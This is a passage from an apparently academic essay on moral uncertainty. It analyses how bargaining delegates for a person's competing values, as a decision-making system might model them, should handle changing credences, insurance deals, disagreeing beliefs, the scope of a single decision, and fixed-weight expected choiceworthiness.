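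Lloyd extends this to changes in credence. If a person has largely given up a moral theory, an old contract should no longer give that theory extensive control over their life. So whenever the person faces a choice, Lloyd models every choice they have faced so far. In each one, the delegates have the person's present evidence and shares of the resources that match the person's present credences. The person should then do whatever these delegates would do about the current choice.

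A system that keeps old deals needs a record of their terms, while one that follows Lloyd's rule can discard the terms but needs a record of every past choice, including the options Ruth turned down and the resources she had. Lloyd accepts that the theory is complicated but replies that its best rivals are too, and suggests that people could use a simpler procedure that approximates it.

### Does the rule also remove insurance?

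Another of Lloyd's examples is a kind of insurance, and its numbers fit a deal about the health of Ruth's brother. Ruth has £100 to give now, to the hospice or the trust. There is also a 20 per cent chance that her brother will fall ill, in which case she will take 100 days of leave and divide them between caring for him and working on a nature reserve. Each version controls half the money and half of any leave. They score each pound and each day as follows:

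| | Family version | Conservation version |
|---|---|---|
| £1 to the hospice | 2 | 1 |
| £1 to the trust | 1 | 2 |
| One day with her brother | 1 | −6 |
| One day on the reserve | −16 | 1 |

Without a deal, each version gets 150 points from the money. If the brother falls ill, the family version loses 750 points over the leave and the conservation version loses 250. Their expected scores are 150 − 0.2 × 750 = 0 and 150 − 0.2 × 250 = 100.

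Both can do better if the family version gives its £50 to the trust and the conservation version promises some of its days to the brother. To choose the number of days, Lloyd uses the *Position Maximin* rule. Each version ranks the deals that leave neither worse off than with no deal and that can't be changed to help one without hurting the other. The rule picks the deal whose lower ranking is highest. All such deals give the full £100 to the trust and between 64.7 and 85.7 days to the brother, so the rule picks the midpoint of 75.2 days. The Nash formula would pick the same deal, but Position Maximin needs only rankings, so it also works for theories that do not judge gambles by their average score.

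Suppose the brother does fall ill. Under Lloyd's rule, Ruth should do what her versions would have agreed to if they had known this from the start. The conservation version loses 7 points for each day Ruth spends with her brother instead of on the reserve, and the family version's £50 is worth 50 points to it. If the illness is certain, those 50 points can make up for about 7 extra days at most, compared with almost 36 when the illness had only a 20 per cent chance. The new midpoint is 55.0 days, so the brother gets 20 fewer days than the conservation version promised.

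The expected scores before anyone knows whether the brother will fall ill show what this does to the two versions:

| | Family version | Conservation version |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 100 |
| The original deal binds | 35.7 | 114.7 |
| Lloyd's rule, and the delegates trust the promise | −32.9 | 142.9 |
| Lloyd's rule, and the delegates foresee it | 17.1 | 92.9 |

When the delegates trust the promise, the family version gives up everything it agreed to trade for insurance and gets back only a fifth of what it was due. It would have been better off with no deal. Lloyd's model assumes the delegates believe that later contracts will hold, so they do trust the promise. They are wrong whenever important news arrives, which is awkward in the same way as having delegates bargain over a lottery that will never be run.

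If the delegates foresee the rule, the family version keeps its £50 for the hospice, because the brother will get 55 days whatever it does now. Both versions then do worse than under the original deal. Lloyd's rule therefore removes the odd result in Dai's case, but it also removes the gains from insurance, which only works if people agree on terms before they know what will happen and stick to them afterwards.

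To keep the insurance and still cancel the deal between Tom and Eve, a designer could cancel only deals that rested on bad evidence and keep those where the evidence was good but the future was uncertain, though the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The size of the universe was already fixed when Tom and Eve made their deal, and the brother's illness may also have started before anyone could detect it.

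A more workable test is whether one side has already given something up. Ruth's family version gave up £50 that it can't get back, whereas Tom and Eve exchanged nothing until they learned the size of the universe, and Dai's delegates never made a deal. This test would protect the insurance and cancel the bets in which neither side has given anything up. It would also prevent useful deals in which nothing changes hands until the facts are known.

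A designer could also limit how much influence a version can sell. If Ruth's conservation version always had to keep at least a fifth of its influence, it could still trade the rest for control of the estate, but she would never live as if it did not exist. The exact limit would be arbitrary, but it would prevent the disturbing result in Dai's case, where a part of someone's values loses all its influence.

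### When a version loses weight

Lloyd's rule for changing weights has a similar effect on Ruth's two years of donations. Suppose her versions start with equal weight and the hospice gets all of the first year's £100. New evidence then raises the family version's weight to 80 per cent. If the original deal binds, the trust gets all of the second £100. If the system ignores the deal and applies the new weights, the trust gets £20. Under Lloyd's rule, with the deal chosen by Position Maximin, the trust gets about £66.

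If the family version's weight had instead fallen to 20 per cent, the recalculated deal would have given the hospice only about £66 in the first year. But the hospice has already spent the full £100. The version that gets paid first keeps what it received, while the version that waits bears the risk that its weight will fall, so delegates who understood this would all want to be paid first.

Lloyd's argument for revising old contracts is strongest when the person has come to think a theory is false. If Ruth's system finds that it based the conservation version on someone else's diary, the version was never one of hers, and nothing is owed to it. But a version may also lose weight because Ruth changed as she got older. If the conservation version was a fair extrapolation of Ruth when it gave up its money, cancelling the debt looks more like breaking a promise than correcting a mistake.

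### Five possible worlds

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, devised an example that shows both the appeal of deals across possible worlds and a reason to limit them. Two thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. There are five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and in each one the agent has to divide its time between work and games. The chance that an hour of work saves the world is *i* times as high in world *i* as in world 1.

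Let pᵢ be the share of time the agent works in world *i*. The world-saving part's score is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, and the games part's score is 5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅. The fallback is worth zero to both parts. If the parts bargain separately in each world, the weighted Nash formula gives two thirds of the time to work in every world. The world-saving part then scores 15 × 2/3 = 10, and the games part scores 5 × 1/3 = 5/3.

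If the world-saving part and the games part make a single bargain before they know which world they are in, the agent plays games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and works all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The world-saving part scores 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 and the games part scores 2. Both do better, for the same reason that Jenny's delegates did better by bargaining over both of her choices at once.

But an agent in world 5 now never plays games, and all it gets in return is that it would have played all day in world 1. Garrabrant thought this mistreats the games part, because a wish to play games is usually *local*, meaning it concerns only the world the person is actually in. Before learning which world that was, the games part would prefer some games in every world to a larger total concentrated in two of them. The world-saving part, by contrast, might care just as much about saving a world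 it isn't in.

Garrabrant therefore divided the games part into five, one for each world, each with a weight of 1/15 and a score of 1 − pᵢ. If S is the world-saving part's score, the formula now maximises

S^(10/15) × (1 − p₁)^(1/15) × (1 − p₂)^(1/15) × … × (1 − p₅)^(1/15)

We can find the winning plan without calculus. Multiplying each games score by 10*i* doesn't change which plan wins, and it turns the formula into the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: S ten times, and 10i(1 − pᵢ) once for each world. These numbers always add to 150, so their ordinary average is 10. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. The winning plan therefore makes every number 10, which gives pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

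| Share of time spent working | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate bargain in each world | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| One bargain, one games part | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One bargain, five games parts | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

The world-saving part scores 10 in the last row, the same as with separate bargains, and the average time for games rises from 33 to 46 per cent. The games parts in worlds 4 and 5 still get less than they would from a separate bargain, but none loses everything.

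This argument does not help with Dai's case if the utilitarian delegates care equally about all possible worlds. Tom loses in the small universe, and his kind of preference is the least likely to be local. In Garrabrant's last plan, the agent does no work in world 1, and the world-saving part does not object because it prefers that the effort go elsewhere. The argument protects Eve in the vast universe more than Tom in the small one. It would help Tom only if he cares about how much good happens in the actual world and sees the vast universe as something that merely might have existed.

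Ruth's family version looks clearly local. It wants her to be near the brother she has, and it gains nothing from the time she would have spent with him if her life had gone differently. It can still insure against his illness. With insurance, it scores 100 if he stays well and about −221 if he falls ill, compared with 150 and −600 without it. A version that wants to do tolerably in every possible world has reason to accept this. The difficulty is that the conservation version has to accept a loss in the world where he falls ill.

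Garrabrant also argued that it can be fair to keep a deal once the outcome is known. In one example, a couple have to move. Bob wants Boston more strongly than Alice wants Atlanta, so they would normally choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would much prefer, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. When no offer comes, they still go to Atlanta, because Bob had the better side of the gamble. Under Lloyd's rule they would presumably go to Boston, since without the chance of California there would have been no reason to favour Alice.

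One reader objected that Bob could have promised to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might suit both of them better. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes efficient compensation isn't possible, because a move is such a large part of a couple's life. Efficient compensation is often impossible when Ruth's versions bargain over her home, too.

### Delegates with different beliefs

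Tom and Eve agree about the odds and trade because they want different things, but delegates might also trade because they disagree about the odds. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a machine that acts for several people with different beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

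If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour. A robot that always gives Alice's score the same weight can't carry out that plan. Whatever the colour, it will give her the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, give Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and cut the cake in half if her weight is in between.

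Critch and Russell proved that a plan is efficient for two such people only if, at every step, it maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

for some fixed starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed since, and E₁ is the score that person now expects. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. Priority therefore shifts towards whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's priority becomes nine times Bob's. After three independent observations that each favoured her beliefs by nine to one, it would be 729 times his.

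When the two people have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights never change. This is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers.

The bet has the same weakness as the deal between Tom and Eve. Once Bob has seen that the cake is red, he would rather divide it. Critch and Russell note that the plan works only if both people are still willing to uphold it. Lloyd's rule would release Bob, because the two would have split the cake if both had known it was red. Under that rule, neither could have expected more than 20.

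Ruth's versions might not disagree about facts in this way. Each is supposed to be Ruth with better information, and one system supplies that information to all of them. If the system tells both versions that her brother has a 20 per cent chance of falling ill, they have nothing to bet on. They might still disagree if reflection had led them to trust different sources, or if they drew different conclusions from inconclusive evidence. Critch and Russell assume that the people have already heard each other's views and still disagree. A designer should check whether Ruth's versions would still disagree after hearing each other's views, because otherwise one of them could lose its influence because of a mistake that the other could have corrected.

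Disagreement is more likely about where Ruth's own values are heading. Lloyd's delegates share the person's beliefs about everything else, but each is certain that its own moral theory is true. Suppose they can pay an infallible oracle to reveal the true theory. Without the oracle, they will settle on a compromise worth 900 to each. With it, the delegate for the true theory will get its favourite option, worth 1,000 minus the fee. Each delegate is sure the oracle will name its own theory, so both would pay any fee below 100. At least one of them must be wrong, but the result is sensible because it gives the person a reason to find out which theory is true.

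If the weights of Ruth's versions are the chances that she would arrive at them, her delegates could reason in the same way. Each would predict her future reactions assuming that she would reach its own version. The shift in priority is then exactly the change in probability that Bayes' theorem requires. For example, if the versions start out equal, and some remark of Ruth's is 60 per cent likely if she is heading for the family version and 40 per cent likely if she is heading for the other, their priorities become 60 and 40. A system that updates the weights this way carries out a plan that both delegates could have accepted at the start, provided it also keeps a fixed exchange rate between their scores, which separate Nash bargains do not.

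If the weights instead measure how much say each version is entitled to, Critch and Russell's result implies that the weights should not change, because all the versions predict Ruth's remark equally well.

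## Choosing how much to treat as one decision

Even if Ruth's versions can keep promises from one bargain to the next, somebody has to decide which choices go into each bargain. A good unit of decision would be determinate, meaning that two competent people would group her choices the same way. It would also avoid *dominated* results, which leave a Pareto improvement available. Finally, it would have to be possible to compute what the delegates would agree on.

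### One plan for a whole life

Newberry and Ord consider convening the parliament once, to settle every option a person might ever face. This avoids dominated results, because no choices are left outside the bargain for the delegates to trade. It also seems to spare the designer from drawing boundaries between decisions.

The difficulty is the number of possible packages. Thirty yes-or-no choices make 2^30, or 1,073,741,824. A computer that scored a million packages a second would need about 18 minutes for thirty choices, but more than 36,000 years for sixty. Uncertainty makes the number far larger. If Ruth had to make a yes-or-no choice after each year's news in the ten-year plan with 1,024 possible histories, the number of possible plans would have 616 digits.

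Those figures exaggerate the problem if each version values each choice independently of the other choices. The system then needs only sixty numbers for two versions' stakes in thirty choices, and it can rank the choices by the ratio of the stakes instead of scoring packages. But it still has to estimate how much a choice Ruth will face at seventy matters to each version, and a faster computer wouldn't help it estimate the stakes in choices nobody has thought of yet.

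A whole-life plan is also less definite than it looks. Kaczmarek and colleagues take the largest model to cover the rest of the agent's life, so the plan's contents depend on when the bargaining starts. If a coin toss settles Ruth's lease in March and the bargaining starts in April, the lease can no longer be traded for the gift. Someone would also have to decide whether the plan covers what happens to her estate after she dies.

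In Plant's Road Ahead example, a larger unit is clearly useful. A student has 40 per cent credence in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk and 60 per cent in one that prioritises relieving poverty. The student must choose between careers in AI safety research and international development, and can also donate to either cause. Time and money are five times as valuable in AI safety as in poverty relief according to the first theory, but twice as valuable in poverty relief according to the second.

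If the theories' representatives divide each resource separately, the student spends 60 per cent of their career in development and 40 per cent in AI safety, and probably does badly at both. Plant suggests the representatives might instead agree on one career and give considerably more of the donations to the other cause.

For a numerical example, we assume that the career and the donations matter equally on both theories, and that splitting the career halves its value. A resource scores 1 on a theory if all of it goes to the theory's less favoured cause. If all of it goes to the theory's favoured cause, it scores 5 on the first theory and 2 on the second.

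| | First theory (40%) | Second theory (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split the career and the donations 60–40 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Career in development, 80% of donations to AI safety | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Each theory gets the same share of the student's total resources in both rows, since 80 per cent of the donations is 40 per cent of everything. The theories don't disagree about which resource matters more. Both gain because the student's career isn't split between them.

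Plant accepts that the largest model is right in principle, and sees its impracticality as a reminder that decisions are complicated. Planning a life is hard even for someone who is certain about morality, but that doesn't mean they should give up and use simplistic rules. An ideal can be correct even if nobody can compute it, just as a chess position can have a best move that no player can find.

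That is a good defence of the whole-life plan as a standard, but a designer also needs a method that comes close to it. Someone with a single set of values can safely decide each part of a plan separately when the choices are independent, because the best option in each choice is also part of the best plan. Delegates who bargain can't rely on this, as in Jenny's case, where two separate bargains leave a 50 per cent chance of a killing that a single bargain rules out.

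### Leaving the boundary to common sense

Newberry and Ord endorse using common sense to decide what counts as one decision. They would convene the parliament when it seems appropriate, such as for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about humans and other vertebrates, 10 care about all animals, including clams, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which isn't the first choice of many but is strongly opposed by none.

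We can't use common sense to decide whether to treat one evening's menu or a year of dinners as one decision. A single evening is a natural unit, but if the delegates were settling a whole year, the 40 might give up pork altogether in return for clams on a few special evenings.

Defining decisions narrowly can separate choices that the delegates need to settle together. People tend to group choices by subject or deadline, but some of the best trades link unrelated matters. Most people would treat whether to kill someone and where to donate money as two decisions, but Jenny's delegates do better when the two are treated as one. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that narrow decisions can lead to dominated sequences of choices.

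They also point out that other approaches to moral uncertainty take the decision situation as given, though some of these are less sensitive to what is counted as one decision. For example, someone who always follows the moral theory they find most credible will make the same choices whether they consider a set of independent choices one at a time or all together.

A fixed rule could replace intuition. For example, the system could settle together everything due in the same calendar quarter. This rule would be easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but its boundaries would be arbitrary. If Ruth's lease ends on 30 June and she has to decide about the gift by 2 July, her versions would have to toss two coins because the dates fall in different quarters.

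### What an agent can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their proposal *decisionism*. On this view, an agent's options at a given time are the plans the agent can then decide to carry out. They argue that this is not arbitrary, because a theory of action under moral uncertainty is meant for agents who are trying to decide what to do.

The proposal builds on an account of options that Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, developed because philosophers had written a great deal about how to rank a person's options but little about what the options are. Hedden set three conditions:

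- The person must be able to take the option.
- The person must believe that they can take it.
- Anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

Hedden imagines a hiker who reaches a fast-flowing creek. She could wade across but seriously doubts it, so it would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. If we count everything she believes she can do as an option, we may tell her to do something impossible. If we count only what she knows she can do, she and a twin with identical beliefs could have different options if the twin's creek is impassable. Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions they can make, so deciding to cross can be an option even for someone who would fail to get across.

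On this view, a person has exactly one set of options at any time. Hedden shows why that matters with a professor who has been invited to write an article. The best outcome is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and not write it, which is what the professor expects to happen after accepting. The professor should decline if the only options are to accept or decline, but should accept and write if that is a separate option. Hedden concludes that the professor should decide to decline. On one prominent account, people can't decide to do what they believe they would fail to do. Even if the professor could decide to accept and write, that decision would probably lead to the worst outcome.

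The same reasoning would rule out some packages that Ruth's versions might want. Suppose they agree that she will give her money to the hospice now and spend the next five summers working on a nature reserve. The system can make the payment, but Ruth has to turn up at the reserve. If she believes she never will, she may not be able to decide on this package.

Decisionism lets Jenny settle both her choices together, but it can't prevent dominated results across decisions made at different times. Hedden discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows he will be right-wing at 60. He can commit $50,000 to left-wing causes at 20 and give $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. At both ages, he would rather make neither gift than both, because they would cancel out. But at each age, he prefers to make the gift available to him then, whatever he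 does at the other age. So he makes both gifts and wastes $100,000.

Hedden argues that this waste doesn't show that the nobleman's preferences are irrational, because he could never decide on the whole sequence at once. If he knew he could bind his later self, he would instead make the early gift and prevent the later one. A machine may be in that position. If it reliably carries out plans it made years earlier, it can decide on much longer sequences than Ruth can, so under decisionism a longer sequence counts as one decision.

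### Whose capacity counts

Kaczmarek and colleagues expect decisionism to select something smaller than a whole-life plan because no human could decide on such a plan now, except perhaps someone who knows they are about to die. They don't discuss a machine that decides on a person's behalf.

If Ruth's own capacity sets the limit, the system will make decisions of a size she would recognise. But it will miss trades that both of her versions want, only because she couldn't keep track of them. The designer could use the extrapolated Ruth's capacity instead, but that capacity depends on how far the extrapolation goes, and it may differ between versions if one plans decades ahead and another lives from year to year.

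If the system's capacity sets the limit, an upgrade can change its verdicts. Suppose Ruth's two versions have equal weight and disagree about three independent matters:

| Matter | Family version | Conservation version |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother's town or the city flat | Prefers the town, by 6 | Prefers the flat, by 4 |
| The hospice or the trust | Prefers the hospice, by 4 | Prefers the trust, by 6 |
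| Whether to adopt a child | Prefers adopting, by 30 | Prefers not adopting, by 2 |

A system that can handle only the first two matters together moves Ruth to her brother's town and gives the money to the trust, so each version scores 6. It then decides the adoption separately by tossing a coin, which brings the expected scores to 21 and 7.

A more capable system handles all three together. Ruth adopts a child, stays in the city and gives the money to the trust, and the versions score 30 and 10. The Nash formula gives these results with either the worst-score or the random dictator fallback. Ruth's values and her versions' weights are the same in both cases, but only the less capable system has her move.

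Both versions do better under the more capable system, so the change is an improvement. But where Ruth should live then depends on how much computing power someone has assigned to the question, and an upgrade may come after she has already moved. As systems improve, decisionism would also approach the whole-life plan, because the human limits that kept the unit small would no longer apply.

Being able to decide on a plan is also different from being able to find the best one. Ruth could decide to follow any list of thirty yes-or-no answers, so each of the billion packages may count as one of her options, although she could never compare them all. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what being able to decide on something requires. If it also required being able to compare the alternatives, the unit would always be computable, but it would depend even more on how much computing the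 system can do.

### Separating independent choices

A simpler proposal is to settle two choices separately whenever no delegate's preferences about one depend on the outcome of the other. The delegates would treat where Ruth lives and whether she buys a car as one decision, because a car is more useful in some places than in others. They could decide on the gift separately.

Jenny's case shows that this doesn't work. Both of her delegates already value the killing and the donation independently, yet settling the two choices separately leads to a dominated result because the delegates disagree about which choice matters more.

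The designer could instead separate choices only when all the delegates agree exactly on how much each choice matters relative to the others, but such agreement would be rare. If one version thinks the lease matters 1.5 times as much as the gift and another thinks it matters 1.4 times as much, they can still make a small trade. Almost every choice would then be grouped with almost every other, and the unit would grow into the whole-life plan. Ignoring small differences would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

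If the choices are independent, a large bargain is easier to compute because the system can apply the same exchange rate to each choice in turn. This is a reason to calculate the choices separately, but it doesn't justify splitting up the bargain.

### The person's own grouping

Since the aim is to serve Ruth's wishes, perhaps the system should group her choices as she does. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) describes tests that could help show how she does this. People who *bracket narrowly* choose as if each part of a decision were the only thing that affected their payoff, while people who *bracket broadly* choose among combinations of all the parts. The tests check whether a person's choices could be explained by either pattern or by an intermediate one called partial-narrow bracketing. If Ruth fits the intermediate pattern, she has no clear set of units for the system to copy.

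Narrow bracketing can also be costly. Suppose someone faces two choices:

- They can gain £45 for certain, or take a 50 per cent chance of gaining £100.
- They can lose £50 for certain, or take a 50 per cent chance of losing £100.

Someone who takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss has an equal chance of ending up £45 ahead or £55 behind. The opposite choices would leave them either £50 ahead or £50 behind, which is £5 better in each case, so the first combination is dominated.

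The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment in 1981 in which people with typical attitudes to gains and losses would choose a dominated combination. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated it in a laboratory with real money, and 28 per cent of participants chose that combination. The proportion was higher in a representative survey of Americans that asked about large hypothetical sums.

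In an earlier version, *Narrow bracketing and dominated choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker used a statistical model of the survey answers to estimate that about 83 per cent of people bracket narrowly. This can be much higher than the share who make dominated choices, because people who bracket narrowly don't always make them. When the researchers presented the decisions in combined form, dominated choices disappeared in the laboratory and became much less common in the survey.

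Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that almost anyone who brackets narrowly will make this mistake and pick a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent choices. The exceptions are people whose willingness to take a gamble never depends on how much money they already have.

The experiments suggest that the system should correct this habit in Ruth, at least in decisions about money, because people stop making the mistake once they can see the combinations. Ruth would therefore probably accept the correction readily, which was Yudkowsky's test for how far a helper may extrapolate a friend's wishes.

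But she may have reasons for keeping some matters apart. She might think that no donation could make up for neglecting her brother, or that it would be wrong to treat time with him as something to trade. The system could show her the available packages and explain what she would lose by deciding separately. If she then chose a package, her earlier grouping was probably a mistake. If she still objected, the system should include the objection in her versions' scores. A package that had looked better for both versions might then turn out not to be.

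### Letting the delegates choose the unit

The versions could also vote on which choices to bundle. But that vote is itself a decision, so its scope must be settled too. They could vote only on whether to combine the lease with the gift, or on how to group all of Ruth's choices at once. These methods may give different results, and choosing between them would require another vote.

Plant raises a similar regress about the theory itself. Someone who is uncertain about morality may also be uncertain whether to bargain, follow their favourite theory or maximise expected choiceworthiness. Plant is not sure that bargaining helps with this.

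The regress does no harm when all the delegates want the same grouping, as Jenny's do when they have equal weights. It matters when bundling helps one delegate and hurts another, as it did when Ruth's versions had to divide her summer and sell a car she never uses. The designer can remove that conflict by making the results of the separate bargains the fallback for the combined one, so that no version can lose by bundling.

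In the summer and car example, the separate bargains gave the family version 6 points and the conservation version 1.5. If those scores are the fallback, the combined bargain changes nothing, because neither version can do better without making the other worse off. Jenny's delegates would still move from their separate coin tosses to the compromise. Using the results of separate bargains as the fallback also protects the conservation version in the bicycle example, which the random dictator fallback did not do.

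The method still needs a list of separate matters to start from. If the designer treats the summer and the car as one matter from the beginning, and the fallback is what happens when the system does nothing, the scores are 10.5 and 1.05. Adding more matters later will not undo the conservation version's loss. So the designer no longer has to decide how much to bundle, but still has to decide what the smallest pieces are. This is often easier because a lease and a gift usually have separate paperwork and deadlines.

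### One case or the whole series

One decision could also include choices made for different people. If the same system acts for a million users, its designers are in effect deciding a million cases at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom such a system acts for the *moral proxy problem*. The system might act for what Thoma calls low-level agents, such as individual users, or for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many systems.

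In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that choosing it is neither irrational nor immoral.

In another case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many people to keep the car in its lane to rule out killing two.

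These choices look different to someone who must choose one policy for many independent cases:

| | Cautious policy | Riskier policy | Chance of a bad total under the riskier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved | 150 people saved on average | Under 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100 |
| 100,000 lane decisions | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average | About 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths |

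Thoma argues that the cautious policy is unreasonable for anyone who controls the whole series, but can be reasonable for someone who faces the choice only once. The two perspectives therefore require different designs. If systems act for individual users, the total results will almost certainly be worse. If they act for designers or regulators, they will make choices that many users would reject, and companies or governments will gain control over matters that individuals used to decide. Thoma adds that before the people affected can negotiate a solution, someone has to settle how to frame the decision.

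When all the cases belong to one person, there is a good argument for treating the whole series as one decision. Suppose Ruth can choose 100 times between £100 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of £300. If she takes the certain £100 every time, she gets £10,000. If she gambles every time, she gets £15,000 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of ending up with under £10,000. Treating the choices as one decision serves her interests because she receives the total.

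This argument is weaker when the cases belong to different people. Suppose a system serves 1,000 people, each with a family version that has 60 per cent of the weight and a conservation version that has 40 per cent. Each person must live either near a brother or in the city. If the system decides each case separately and selects the more likely option, all 1,000 people move near their brothers. If it treats the series as one decision, it could move 600 and leave 400 in the city.

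The second policy gives each kind of version its proportional share overall. But if Ruth is among the 400, her family version gains nothing from a stranger living near their own brother. Trades between users work better for aims such as increasing the total money that goes to conservation, where it doesn't matter whose money it is. Even then, Ruth may not have agreed to let the system trade her choices for someone else's.

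Designers still have to consider the whole series of decisions when they choose the rules. In the moral marketplace, for example, the lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley, which might look like a small concession in a single case. If systems using that lottery will face the same choice 1,000 times, their designer should expect them to push about 100 men.

One option is to choose the voting rule, the fallback and the attitude to risk with all users in mind, but keep each bargain within one person's life unless users agree to trade with each other. This would prevent the system from sacrificing Ruth's home to balance results across strangers. It would not remove Thoma's conflict, because a rule that gives the best results across a million people may still take risks with Ruth's life that no version of her would choose.

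## Using fixed weights so that grouping does not matter

Any boundaries a designer draws around a decision will be partly arbitrary. The boundaries would matter less if the system used a rule that gave the same results for every grouping. One such rule multiplies each delegate's scores by a fixed weight for that delegate, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

### Why a fixed sum gives the same results

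Suppose Ruth has to choose a home *x* and a gift *y*. Delegate *i* gives the home a score of uᵢ(x) and the gift a score of vᵢ(y), and its score for the package is the sum of the two. If the delegate's multiplier is wᵢ, the total for the package is

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(x) + vᵢ(y)) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(y)

where Σ means adding up over all the delegates. On the right-hand side, the first sum depends only on the home and the second only on the gift. The best package therefore combines the home with the highest first sum and the gift with the highest second sum, and the system would pick the same two if it took them one at a time. Each further choice just adds another sum.

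The proof assumes that no delegate's view of the gift depends on the home, and that Ruth can combine any home with any gift. If she had to buy the home out of her inheritance, a more expensive home would leave less to give away, and the system would have to choose the two together. Ties are a minor exception, because the system may pick either of two homes with the same total, and the delegates may care which.

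If all the multipliers are positive, the result is also Pareto efficient, because any Pareto improvement would raise the total. This holds even when the choices are years apart and nobody has made any promises, as long as the multipliers stay the same.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule of this kind is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) as the default way to act under moral uncertainty. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness, the sum Bostrom had doubts about. It treats moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's weather.

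In one of the book's examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Suppose she has 30 per cent credence in a theory on which the nets are better by 10 units and 70 per cent in a theory on which the meal is better by 1 unit. Weighted by her credences, the nets' advantage is 3 units and the meal's is 0.7, so the nets win.

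Ruth's total is an expected value only if her versions' weights are probabilities. If the weights measure how much say each version gets, the proof still works, but a designer can't justify the rule by comparing it to a sensible gamble.

In either case, the rule needs a common scale. If we multiply all of the common-sense delegate's scores by 100, the Nash formula gives the same result. But in a sum with equal weights, the common-sense delegate now wins the money, by 100 points to 19, as well as the killing.

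*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows how much can depend on the scale. Someone torn between total and average utilitarianism could assume that the two theories agree about the stakes in worlds with one inhabitant. The real world has billions, so total utilitarianism would then decide nearly every choice, even if the person had much more credence in average utilitarianism. If the person instead assumed that the theories agree about the stakes in worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism would decide nearly every choice.

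### How the unit of decision comes back

A designer can create a common scale by giving every theory's scores the same spread, as variance voting does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a method *narrow* if it equalises the spread separately within each decision, and *broad* if it does so once across all the decisions a person might face. With equal weights, the narrow method left both of Jenny's choices tied. The table shows the results with unequal weights.

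| Utilitarian weight | Spread equalised within each choice | Spread equalised over all four packages |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Let two die, help the homeless | Let two die, fund extinction work |
| 60% | Kill one, fund extinction work | Let two die, fund extinction work |
| 94% | Kill one, fund extinction work | Let two die, fund extinction work |
| 97% | Kill one, fund extinction work | Kill one, fund extinction work |

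The narrow method gives both delegates the same stake in each yes-or-no choice, so the one with the larger weight wins both.

Both delegates' scores over the four packages run from −10 to 10 with a variance of 90.5, so they are already equally spread out. If the utilitarian delegate's weight is *p*, the compromise has a weighted total of 9 and the utilitarian's favourite has 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. The favourite wins only if *p* is above 0.95.

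Narrow methods can also go round in circles. Suppose three versions of Ruth have equal weight and rank three homes as follows:

- Family: the brother's town, the village, the city flat.
- Conservation: the village, the city flat, the brother's town.
- Music: the city flat, the brother's town, the village.

If she has to choose between two homes at a time, a narrow method picks the town over the village, the village over the flat and the flat over the town, each time by two versions to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can produce such cycles, which is one reason they prefer broad methods. An even more important reason, they think, is that a broad method lets a theory treat some decisions as higher-stakes than others.

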